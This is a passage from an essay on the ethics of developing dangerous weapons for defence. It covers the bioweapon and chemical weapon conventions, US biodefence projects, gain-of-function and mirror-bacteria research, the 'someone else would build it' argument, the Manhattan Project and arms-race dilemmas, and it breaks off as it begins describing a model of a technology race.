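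The Holy See ratified the treaty in September 2017, and that November Pope Francis condemned the "very possession" of nuclear weapons. He cited the risk of accidental detonation as well as the threat of use, so his objection also applied to states that never intended to fire their weapons. At Hiroshima in 2019 he called possession immoral. His successor, Leo XIV, also criticised nuclear deterrence in a January 2026 message for the World Day of Peace, describing it as based on fear and domination by force instead of law, justice and trust.

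Francis could have reached this conclusion without rejecting John Paul II's principle. In 1982, John Paul II accepted deterrence only as a stage on the way to disarmament. By 2017 there were far fewer warheads than during the Cold War, but the nuclear states were replacing old systems with new ones and had set no date for disarming.

The nuclear states mostly answer that deterrence has worked. The major nuclear powers have not gone to war with each other, but according to Bundy, the idea that nuclear weapons were indispensable to this peace is only an assumption, "not open to proof". Their answer also doesn't address Lackey's objection, because peace in Europe benefits Europeans, and someone in a neutral country in Africa or South America could still ask why they should share the danger.

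*Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (Sagan, 2023) proposes a policy between abolition and current US policy. The United States would aim its weapons at an enemy's military power and senior leaders instead of its population, and would never plan a nuclear strike on a target that conventional weapons could destroy. It would not threaten to kill civilians, even in reprisal for the killing of American civilians. These changes would answer much of the objection to threatening the innocent, but the arsenal would remain, and with it the risk of an accident or of a later president aiming it at cities again.

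## Making a weapon in small amounts to prepare a defence

Some defences need only a sample of the threat. The vaccine laboratory needed a live virus, and engineers testing gas masks may need a little nerve agent. Even a small sample can leak or be stolen, and other governments may think the work is preparation for an attack. Two treaties allow such work but limit it in different ways.

### What the two conventions allow

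The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. In the first paragraph of Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". Whether a state may keep anthrax therefore depends on its purpose and on whether the amount fits that purpose. A few vials in a vaccine laboratory are lawful, but a tonne of dried spores is not, because no vaccine test could need that much. The second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes or in war, with no exception for protection.

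Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, traces the omission to the negotiations. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents and weapons, and in an earlier paper Britain had proposed opening suspicious research to international investigation. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left research out. The Convention also has no numerical limits and no inspectors.

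The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also permits work for protective purposes, but it strictly limits the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve and blister agents. These have little or no legitimate use outside research, medicine and protection, according to the British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total. It must normally make them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, according to the treaty text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.

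A state that plans a new small-scale facility must declare its exact location and submit an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams at least 180 days before the facility starts work, according to the OPCW (2020), which administers the treaty. Inspectors then visit the site, and any member state can request a short-notice inspection of a place it suspects.

A state that keeps to the one-tonne limit can test its gas masks but could not fight a large chemical war, whatever it secretly intends. The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the treaty, and Russia about 40,000, though a single tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people. Numerical limits would achieve less for germs, because germs reproduce. A government could keep a lawful sample in a freezer for years and later grow a stockpile from it. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore has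 to rely much more on a state's purpose in keeping germs.

### Why purpose is hard to verify

To protect people against a germ, scientists need to know how it infects them, how it evades the immune system, which drugs it resists and how it spreads. Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that anyone developing a new biological weapon would need the same knowledge.

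In 1970, Leitenberg looked for features that distinguish offensive from defensive research. He concluded that one could perhaps tell them apart, but largely by knowing or suspecting the purpose of the country's whole programme. He later acknowledged that this was circular, since that purpose is what an outsider wants to find out.

Lists of warning signs can also fail to distinguish weapons work from defensive work. In 1993 an American military intelligence centre compared biological weapons facilities with legitimate ones on forty characteristics. The signs of a weapons facility included military funding, dangerous strains, heavy security and medical staff trained to treat infections. These signs distinguish a weapons plant from an ordinary drug factory fairly well, but a military laboratory that tests vaccines could have many of them.

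People who infer a purpose from a capability can easily be wrong. In 2001 a German group called the Sunshine Project accused the German army's laboratories of doing offensive work, partly because they had a strain of the bacterium that causes tularemia that resisted two antibiotics. Leitenberg explains that the strain came from a Swedish defence laboratory and already had the resistance, which was a routine research marker. Neither antibiotic was a preferred treatment for the disease.

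Governments make the same kind of inference about their enemies. In 2002 American officials accused Cuba of having at least a limited offensive research effort, and some told the New York Times that Cuba had been experimenting with anthrax. The United States had itself experimented with anthrax continuously since 1969. The officials may have had better evidence, but they didn't publish it.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

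A week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret American projects. The government said all three were defensive.

In a project called Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, the CIA studied a small Soviet bomb designed to scatter germs. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy such bombs. Its spies couldn't obtain one, so a contractor built a model and tested how well it dispersed harmless substitutes for germs. The model had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon.

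For Project Bacchus, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. They wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same without governments noticing. The factory produced two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax.

Project Jefferson began with a 1997 Russian paper about a modified strain of anthrax that overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to give American soldiers a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would work against the new strain. Russia promised a sample but never sent one, so the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make up to a gram of the strain itself. Enemark writes as though the agency had already made it. But on the day of the disclosure, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that no one in the United States had made the strain, though the Pentagon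 intended to proceed after further legal review.

Clarke gave the government's legal defence in a briefing transcribed in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). She said the Convention allows purely defensive work and lets a state keep small quantities of a known agent for study. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House had similarly concluded that Clear Vision was lawful because its intent was defensive.

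This defence is more convincing for germs than for bombs. Enemark observes that the Convention's second paragraph bans devices "designed" for hostile use, and that a device's design doesn't depend on its owner's intentions. On this reading, Clear Vision was illegal even if its only purpose was to protect people. The legality of Bacchus was doubtful too, because its equipment could have made real anthrax.

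However, the Convention doesn't specify how complete a bomb must be to count as one, and even the people who wrote it were not clear about this. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, told the New York Times that the secret research as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". Enemark cites him as saying that the Convention was never meant to allow delivery devices for defensive purposes. American law may have added to the confusion, because the statute implementing the Convention exempts delivery systems for protective purposes.

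Older American policy doesn't settle the matter either. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, issued a memorandum that still allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs if it was necessary to plan defences. According to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*, a 1975 memorandum on the new Convention authorised studies of American vulnerability but not the creation of new germs or ways of weaponising them. In 1989 the head of the army's biodefence laboratory told the Senate that the Convention prohibited research to make germs more virulent.

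Critics also objected that the projects together looked like a weapons programme, whose main parts are a model bomb, a germ factory and a germ that defeats a vaccine. Some officials from President Clinton's administration admitted that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done all three. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that members of the Convention use to reassure each other.

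Clarke said that the government had thoroughly reviewed all the work and briefed Congress. But former officials told the reporters that the Pentagon never informed the White House about its germ factory, and that nobody briefed Clinton on any of the projects. It is hard to show other countries that work is defensive when the president doesn't know about it.

Secrecy may also have helped keep inspections out of the Convention. In the summer of 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added them. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason. Clarke denied this, though she said the agreement would have made biodefence very hard.

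### The Soviet programme

Foreign governments had good reason to suspect that defensive work might hide a weapons programme, because the Soviet Union had hidden one. In 1973, shortly after signing the Convention, it set up Biopreparat. Outsiders took it for a pharmaceutical complex that made vaccines, but the military funded it to develop biological weapons. Nearly 50 institutes and factories, including Biopreparat, worked on weapons under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. In 1992, Russia's deputy foreign minister admitted that the offensive programme had run from 1946 until March of that year (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

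The three American projects were much smaller than the Soviet programme. They involved harmless substitutes or a plan to make a gram of bacteria, whereas the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons. But outsiders could see this difference only if they knew the size of both programmes, and the West learned the full size of the Soviet one from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. An earlier hint came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

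Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that the Soviet government decided to expand its programme at about the time the United States was ending its own. One reason may have been that the Soviets did not believe the American programme was ending. The defector Ken Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. Yet the United States had ordered the destruction of its whole stockpile, and some 2,200 researchers and technicians had lost their jobs. If even these measures did not persuade a suspicious rival, a few pages of annual declarations may not either.

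### The anthrax letters

Within weeks of the New York Times report, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. When the Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010, it said that Ivins had acted alone and that the spores came from a flask in his care.

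The scientific evidence was weaker than this suggests. A National Research Council committee reviewed it at the FBI's request and concluded in 2011 that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The FBI answered that it had never relied on science alone. It also had circumstantial evidence, such as the late hours Ivins spent in the laboratory before the attacks.

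The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also thinks that the anthrax used in the worst biological attack in US history probably came from an American biodefence laboratory, one with capabilities far beyond those of any terrorist.

The government responded by expanding that effort. Tucker reports that civilian biodefence spending was $414 million in 2001 and that the government requested $7.6 billion for 2005. By June 2004, more than 11,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous germs and toxins. Tucker thought trusted insiders were more likely than burglars to steal a pathogen, and pointed out that background checks had not stopped some CIA and FBI employees from becoming spies.

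Training more defenders adds to the danger even when every project is lawful and almost everyone is honest, because small individual risks add up. If each of those 11,000 people had a one-in-100,000 chance of misusing their access in a given year (an invented figure), there would be a roughly 10 percent chance every year that at least one of them did.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

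The expected threat can also be natural. In 2011 it emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people.

The researchers said their results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. An American government advisory board at first asked the journals to leave out important details. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

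Supporters still claim much the same benefits, which Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* describes as predicting how viruses evolve and developing vaccines. But a wild virus may become contagious through different changes from those scientists found in the laboratory. The experiments usefully prove that a dangerous change is possible, but they are less reliable for predicting which change will occur.

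Estimates of the accident risk vary widely. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of past laboratory infections to estimate the danger from one laboratory working for one year on a contagious, deadly flu virus. They put the chance of causing a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and the number of people it could kill at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives between 200 and 1.4 million expected deaths.

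Fouchier replied that these records came from laboratories with weaker precautions than his. He calculated that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, but no laboratory has nearly enough experience to support such a number. The estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby is more believable, but its range is too wide to settle whether the benefits are worth the risk.

Lipsitch and Alison Galvani therefore asked whether scientists could get the benefits in another way. They cited the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. It requires an experiment to yield useful results that can't be obtained by other means. They argued that safer studies could do more to improve flu vaccines and treatments. This argument is stronger than one about accident rates alone, because even a small risk of a pandemic is unjustified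 if a safer study could provide the same benefits.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and assigned a panel to vet such work. Reason (2025) reports critics' complaint that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The critics also say that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded dangerous coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, and that the panel never vetted it. NIH officials denied that the Wuhan work met the government's definition of restricted research.

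The government announced broader rules in 2024, but an executive order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and called for the rules to be replaced. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, say the 2024 policy was introduced and then quickly rescinded.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could cause serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a germ more harmful or contagious, making it resistant to a vaccine, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, an independent panel must confirm that it falls outside the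 ban before a federal agency may fund it.

The policy says that such research should not happen "in any circumstance", but also that it does not prohibit vaccines and other medical countermeasures. A footnote to the definition says that their benefits should be weighed against the possible harm. The list of outcomes includes a strain of anthrax that resists a vaccine, so a new Project Jefferson would probably depend on how officials read that footnote. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance.

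Some infectious disease experts fear the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, as Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports. Others might think the ban is too weak, because stopping privately funded research would require further legislation. The policy also generally permits purely computational work, including using software to design new germs.

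### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. No one has built one, and the scientists thought this was at least a decade away. At least one of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell.

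They feared that immune systems would often fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria could not attack it. It might then spread across the world and fatally infect people, animals and plants. They recommended against research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

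One reason to make a few mirror bacteria in a secure laboratory would be to develop drugs against them. But scientists have doubted that countermeasures would be enough. Drugs might save some people, but it is hard to see how anyone could treat every wild plant and animal. Researchers can also study much of the danger without a living organism, for example by testing how the immune system responds to individual mirror molecules.

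Mirror bacteria are very unlikely to arise naturally, so people will face this threat only if someone builds them. The defensive case for making them is therefore much weaker than it was for bird flu, which already existed and was changing. The risk that a hostile state might build them in secret is a reason to prepare drugs using harmless mirror molecules rather than to create the first mirror organism. The American policy of 2026 explicitly includes creating mirror organisms among the harmful outcomes it covers.

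### Conditions for defensive research

Most critics of the American projects accept that some defensive work needs dangerous samples. The conditions they propose cover whether the work is necessary, whether something safer would do, whether the amount is as small as possible, whether outsiders have reviewed the work, and how much of it is public. The three projects of 2001 met these conditions to different degrees.

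| | Clear Vision | Bacchus | Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a threat | Reports of a country seeking the bombs | General worry about terrorists | Published Russian strain |
| Alternative tried first | Buying an original | None reported | Asking Russia for a sample |
| Amount | Partial model, harmless substitutes | Two pounds of harmless bacteria | Plan for a gram or less |
| Review outside the agency | White House and other departments, after work began | White House not told | Under way at disclosure |
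| Public before 2001 report | No | No | No |

Jefferson was the most dangerous of the three because it would have used real anthrax, but it also had the clearest protective purpose. The strain probably existed, soldiers were relying on the vaccine, and a test could show whether they needed a better one. Even so, the CIA had earlier hesitated to make the strain because it had no specific report of an adversary turning it into a weapon.

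Tucker would permit a project like Jefferson in rare cases, with the president's authorisation, but would ban making new germs to find out what an enemy *might* do. He argues that scientists are poor at predicting this because they tend to assume an enemy would approach a technical problem as they would. Enemark adds that so many modifications are possible that a country preparing for all of them would end up in an arms race with itself. In one of his examples, scientists at Saint Louis University developed a treatment for an enhanced mousepox virus, then enhanced cowpox, which can infect people.

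However, a rule against anticipating threats could have led a defender to prepare for the wrong weapons while waiting for good evidence, because the Soviet Union hid the extent of its programme for many years. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, call this kind of research critical to biodefence, since governments are supposed to use threat assessments to decide which countermeasures to develop first. But a government can't learn which germs its enemy has by inventing new ones itself.

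Tucker suggests preparing for unknown germs by developing drugs that work against many diseases and by learning to produce new countermeasures within weeks or months. He cites the rapid development of a diagnostic test for SARS in 2003. Enemark is more cautious because people still died of SARS, which nobody had designed to escape detection. The COVID-19 pandemic supports both views. Scientists designed vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but about 1.5 million people had died by the time Britain authorised the first of them in December 2020. Broad defences are safer than making new pathogens, but they don't fully replace knowing the threat in advance.

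Keeping the quantity small reduces the risk more for some agents than for others. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so a gram of it can harm only a limited number of people. A contagious flu virus could start a pandemic by infecting one laboratory worker, so the decision to make any at all matters far more than the amount.

The reviewers also need to be independent of the people who want the project. When Tucker was writing, each American agency checked its own compliance with the Convention, and he feared that agency lawyers would be under pressure to find loopholes. He wanted a board drawn from several departments that would report to the intelligence committees in Congress. The 2026 policy requires members of its review panel to have no conflicts of interest and the panel to report publicly every year. However, federal agencies set up the panel, and government officials sit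 on it.

Openness is the hardest condition to satisfy, because publishing everything could teach an attacker how to defeat a vaccine or make a virus more contagious. Tucker proposes listing every project, including classified ones, but omitting sensitive technical details. Such a list would not convince a government determined to believe the worst, but it would give others less reason for suspicion. For example, the United States could have declared its plan to test its vaccine against a published Russian strain and kept secret whether the vaccine worked.

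## Whether it matters that someone else would build it anyway

The replaceability argument is that building something is permissible, or even required, because someone else would build it anyway and would do it worse. A scientist considering a job at a laboratory that makes dangerous samples may think that turning it down would change nothing, because another scientist would take it. Governments often think this way about enemy states, and some AI companies about their competitors.

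### George the chemist

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job, which supports them, greatly strains the family. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist says that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who would probably advance the research faster. He is making the offer partly because this other candidate alarms him.

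A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, would tell George to accept, since his family would gain and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks many people would doubt that this answer is right. He traces the answer to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If that is true, it makes no difference in itself whether George does the research or lets his rival do it.

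Williams's objection is about integrity, by which he means the connection between people's actions and their deepest convictions. The utilitarian treats George's opposition to chemical weapons as one satisfaction among many, and tells him to give it up if it is outweighed. In this case it is outweighed largely because of what his rival wants to do. Someone who always followed such advice would let other people's bad intentions determine how he lived.

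A consequentialist can reply that George is being squeamish and putting his own conscience ahead of other people's welfare. Williams answers that this gives George no new reason to accept the job. George's revulsion expresses a belief that the work is wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's interests, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false. That is fair, but his revulsion doesn't show that the belief is true either, and the people the weapons might kill could reasonably ask why his convictions should count for more than their safety.

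Williams himself did not think integrity should always come first. In his other example, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks that George should refuse the job but that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. He doesn't fully explain the difference, but Jim's situation is much clearer than George's. Jim knows that all twenty will otherwise die at once, and the captives are begging him to accept. George has only the older man's opinion of another chemist's zeal, and nobody can say whether taking the job would save anyone. Most people who build dangerous things because of a rival are about as uncertain of the effect as George is.

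### Glover on "if I don't do it, someone else will"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed a scientist much like George and was more sympathetic to the argument. He saw that it could also excuse a hired killer, or a torturer for the South African police, since someone else would soon take either job. Most people wouldn't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if one judges acts by the difference they make.

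Glover separates the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have qualms, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit decides that he has harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm, even though no one could detect that fraction. By this principle of divisibility, a chemist who does a hundredth of the work on a nerve agent can't treat that share as nothing. However, the principle doesn't help if another chemist would have done the same share.

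Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help either. The philosopher David Lyons argued that the description of "that" must include every fact that affects the outcome. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*, and the answer is the same as for one person.

Glover thinks a better reply is to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, while the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. Accepting the job makes weapons research look more respectable to colleagues, while refusing on principle makes it look less so and lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Glover says that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Such effects can reinforce themselves, in what he calls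 a spiral. When fewer people buy a currency, for example, others lose confidence in it and even fewer buy it. Similarly, if enough good chemists refused to work on weapons, other good chemists might avoid the field too.

Taking the job can also affect the scientist. Glover imagines one who works as slowly as he can without losing his job. He has to deceive his employers continually, and Glover doubts that the habit would stay confined to one part of his life. This is a problem for George's adviser, because the public benefits from hiring George only to the extent that he does less than his rival would. If George works honestly, that benefit is only the difference between his ordinary diligence and his rival's zeal.

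Side effects don't always count against taking the job. The scientist might be so obscure that nobody would notice a refusal, and might have a large family and no hope of other work. Glover thinks we should then accept the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks the principle gives too much importance to one's own virtue. He says we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think refusing was a mistake.

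Glover's conclusion is easier to accept for a weapons chemist than for a torturer. A torturer deliberately hurts a particular person, and a constraint against torture holds even if someone else would do it instead. The chemist exposes people to a risk, and they are no worse off if another chemist would have exposed them to the same one. But this is true only when one builder replaces another. The laboratory has one vacancy, so if George fills it, his rival can't. A country that builds a bomb doesn't usually stop its enemy from building one, so the world may end up with two. To justify its own bomb, the country has to show that it would make the enemy's less dangerous, perhaps by deterring the enemy from using it.

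### Professor Procrastinate and other people's wrongs

The replaceability argument assumes that what one ought to do now can depend on wrongs that people will predictably do. Philosophers have debated this assumption mostly in cases where the future wrongs are the person's own. The standard example comes from Holly Smith in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known version in 1986. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, the student will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but she wouldn't write them if she agreed to.

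Actualists think she ought to decline, because things would actually turn out better if she declined than if she agreed. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter as saying that we should evaluate options by what agents would do if they adopted them. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform.

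Each view has an awkward result. If the student's life depended on the comments, possibilists would still say that the Professor ought to agree, although the student would die if she did. They usually add that she has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write the comments. This resembles the duty to guard a weapon that one ought not to have built. Actualism seems to let her off too easily, since her own laziness excuses her from helping.

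Actualism also appears to give her duties she can't fulfil together, because she ought to decline and also ought to agree and write the comments. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) gives Jackson and Pargetter's answer. If the Professor agreed and wrote the comments, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write them after agreeing, so she would no longer have a duty to decline. She can therefore do everything she ought to do. This solves the logical problem, but her laziness still excuses her.

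When someone else will do the wrong, possibilists don't count that person's acts among the agent's options, because they ask for the best series of acts that the agent can perform. Michael Zimmerman, a leading possibilist, says that what matters is what one can control. So neither actualism nor possibilism rules out a government's taking an enemy's future weapons as given. Someone who thinks George should ignore what his rival would do needs another reason, such as integrity or a moral constraint.

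The debate is more useful for judging the claim that every developer should stop but the others won't. Suppose several laboratories are developing the same dangerous technology. They could all stop together, and a possibilist who treated them as a single agent would say they ought to. It doesn't follow that one laboratory ought to stop alone, because if the most careful one stopped, a less careful one might finish first. Carrying out only part of the best plan can be worse than not starting it, as when the Professor agrees and then writes nothing.

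But the directors of that laboratory must also predict their own behaviour. Suppose they promise to work carefully and to stop if the danger becomes too great. Like the Professor, they can keep their promise, but they might not if money were short or a rival were close. If they justify building by saying that their rivals *could* stop but won't, and that they themselves *could* be careful, they are applying actualism to their rivals and possibilism to themselves. If their rivals' predictable wrongdoing is relevant to whether they should build, so is their own.

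Whether others will stop may also depend on the laboratory predicting that they won't. Suppose three laboratories would each stop if the other two did, but all continue because they expect the others to continue. Their predictions are correct, yet all three would stop if each made a credible offer to stop together. A laboratory in this position should at least make that offer before treating its rivals' behaviour as fixed.

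If the others do stop, it would be unfair to continue. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip voting, because nobody else has to vote harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on the essay, points out that people who care about fairness may object to unfairness even when it burdens nobody. A laboratory that kept building while its rivals held back would be acting unfairly by either standard, since it would also put them in danger.

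### The Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had unusually good reasons to fear a rival. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard worried that Hitler would get a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, disliked the idea of making one. He decided to work on it because he thought that if Germany had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation with another could deter Hitler from using it. He did not expect an Allied bomb to take the place of a German one.

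Late in 1944, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. He asked to leave and left by the end of the year. In a 1985 essay he recalled also being shocked earlier that year when General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

Histories usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Most of the others stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. According to Rotblat, some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers.

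A defensive reason for building a weapon justifies the work only while the reason lasts. When it disappears, the builders need a new justification that would have been good enough to start the project, because the money and effort already spent don't make the weapon less dangerous. Ending the war with Japan might have been such a justification, but it involved using the bomb. Rotblat had joined to prevent anyone from using one, so the new purpose needed a separate moral argument. The physicist Richard Feynman later faulted himself for never reconsidering why he was working on the bomb once Germany had been defeated.

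Builders should therefore decide in advance what would remove their reason for building, and keep checking whether it has happened. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having a bomb, but secrecy kept most of the Manhattan Project's scientists from learning this. The officials who had recruited them to beat Hitler should have told them.

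It is less clear that builders have to leave. Rotblat's departure probably did not delay the bomb, and he had to hide his reasons from his colleagues, so his leaving couldn't influence them either. But staying gave the others little influence over how the bomb was used. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned the president not to use it against Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms, and the petition probably never reached him.

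Rotblat had much more effect later. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Glover had this kind of side effect in mind, although Rotblat couldn't have counted on it in 1944. Rotblat's later work also suggests that people who have helped build a weapon owe some continuing effort to control it, whether they leave or stay.

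The philosopher John Forge, writing in Philosophy Now, would like scientists to refuse war research under any circumstances. He points out that nuclear weapons are still here long after their inventors' original intentions faded. He doesn't blame Szilard, because the bomb itself made everyone see the problem. But if Germany had been close to a bomb, a general refusal by Allied scientists could have left only Hitler with one. It seems better to treat the weapon's long life as a major drawback from the beginning than to rule out the work entirely.

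### The security dilemma

Building a weapon can also cause a rival to build one. In a security dilemma, one side's defensive preparations make others feel threatened and arm in turn, which may leave everyone less safe. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) cites Immanuel Kant's complaint that standing armies provoke other nations to prepare for war. He also quotes Albert Einstein, who signed the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb and wrote in 1946 that one "cannot simultaneously prevent and prepare for war".

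*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) identifies two conditions that make the dilemma more likely. States may believe that whoever attacks first has the advantage, or they may be unable to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Regan and Davidovic think weapons that use AI to find or select targets can create both, because they promise great speed and their most important features are in software that other states can't see. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether armed drones have attacked without human oversight.

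Just war theory has traditionally covered when a state may go to war and how it may fight. In recent decades philosophers have added *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war. Regan and Davidovic accept that a state may develop AI-enabled weapons to protect its people, but they think it has two duties when it does so.

One duty is to test the weapon rigorously before deploying it and to review whether it can comply with international law. They want testing to continue throughout the weapon's life, especially when it moves to a new environment, and to compare the weapon with alternatives that don't use AI. The other duty is to develop the weapon in ways that minimise the chance of a security dilemma, because frightened rivals may rush their own weapons into service without testing them. A state should therefore avoid boasting of a decisive advantage or declaring an arms race. It can publish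 its testing procedures, agree with other states on limits, and perhaps let outsiders watch a system operate without seeing its algorithms.

The duty to avoid frightening others is unusual because it makes a state partly responsible for how others see it. It can only require reasonable steps, since some rivals will be suspicious whatever a state does. Soviet officials were suspicious even when the United States actually gave up its germ weapons. The duty also conflicts with deterrence by threat. Regan and Davidovic say that a state has to show enough strength to discourage an attack without claiming overwhelming superiority.

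Lubin finds that international law does little to regulate such preparations, and notes that *jus ante bellum* has no settled meaning. He also reports the philosopher Roger Wertheimer's complaint that writers on the subject present policies they already favour as principles of just war. This is a reasonable worry about the label, but the duties Regan and Davidovic describe don't depend on the label. Anyone who thinks it wrong to expose people to avoidable risks has a reason to test weapons and to avoid provoking rivals into deploying untested ones.

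### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a mathematical model to show how competition can reduce safety. It is an early theoretical model that uses no data about real companies or states. They designed it for AI but say that it could apply to other technologies where finishing first is a large advantage. It works as follows:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
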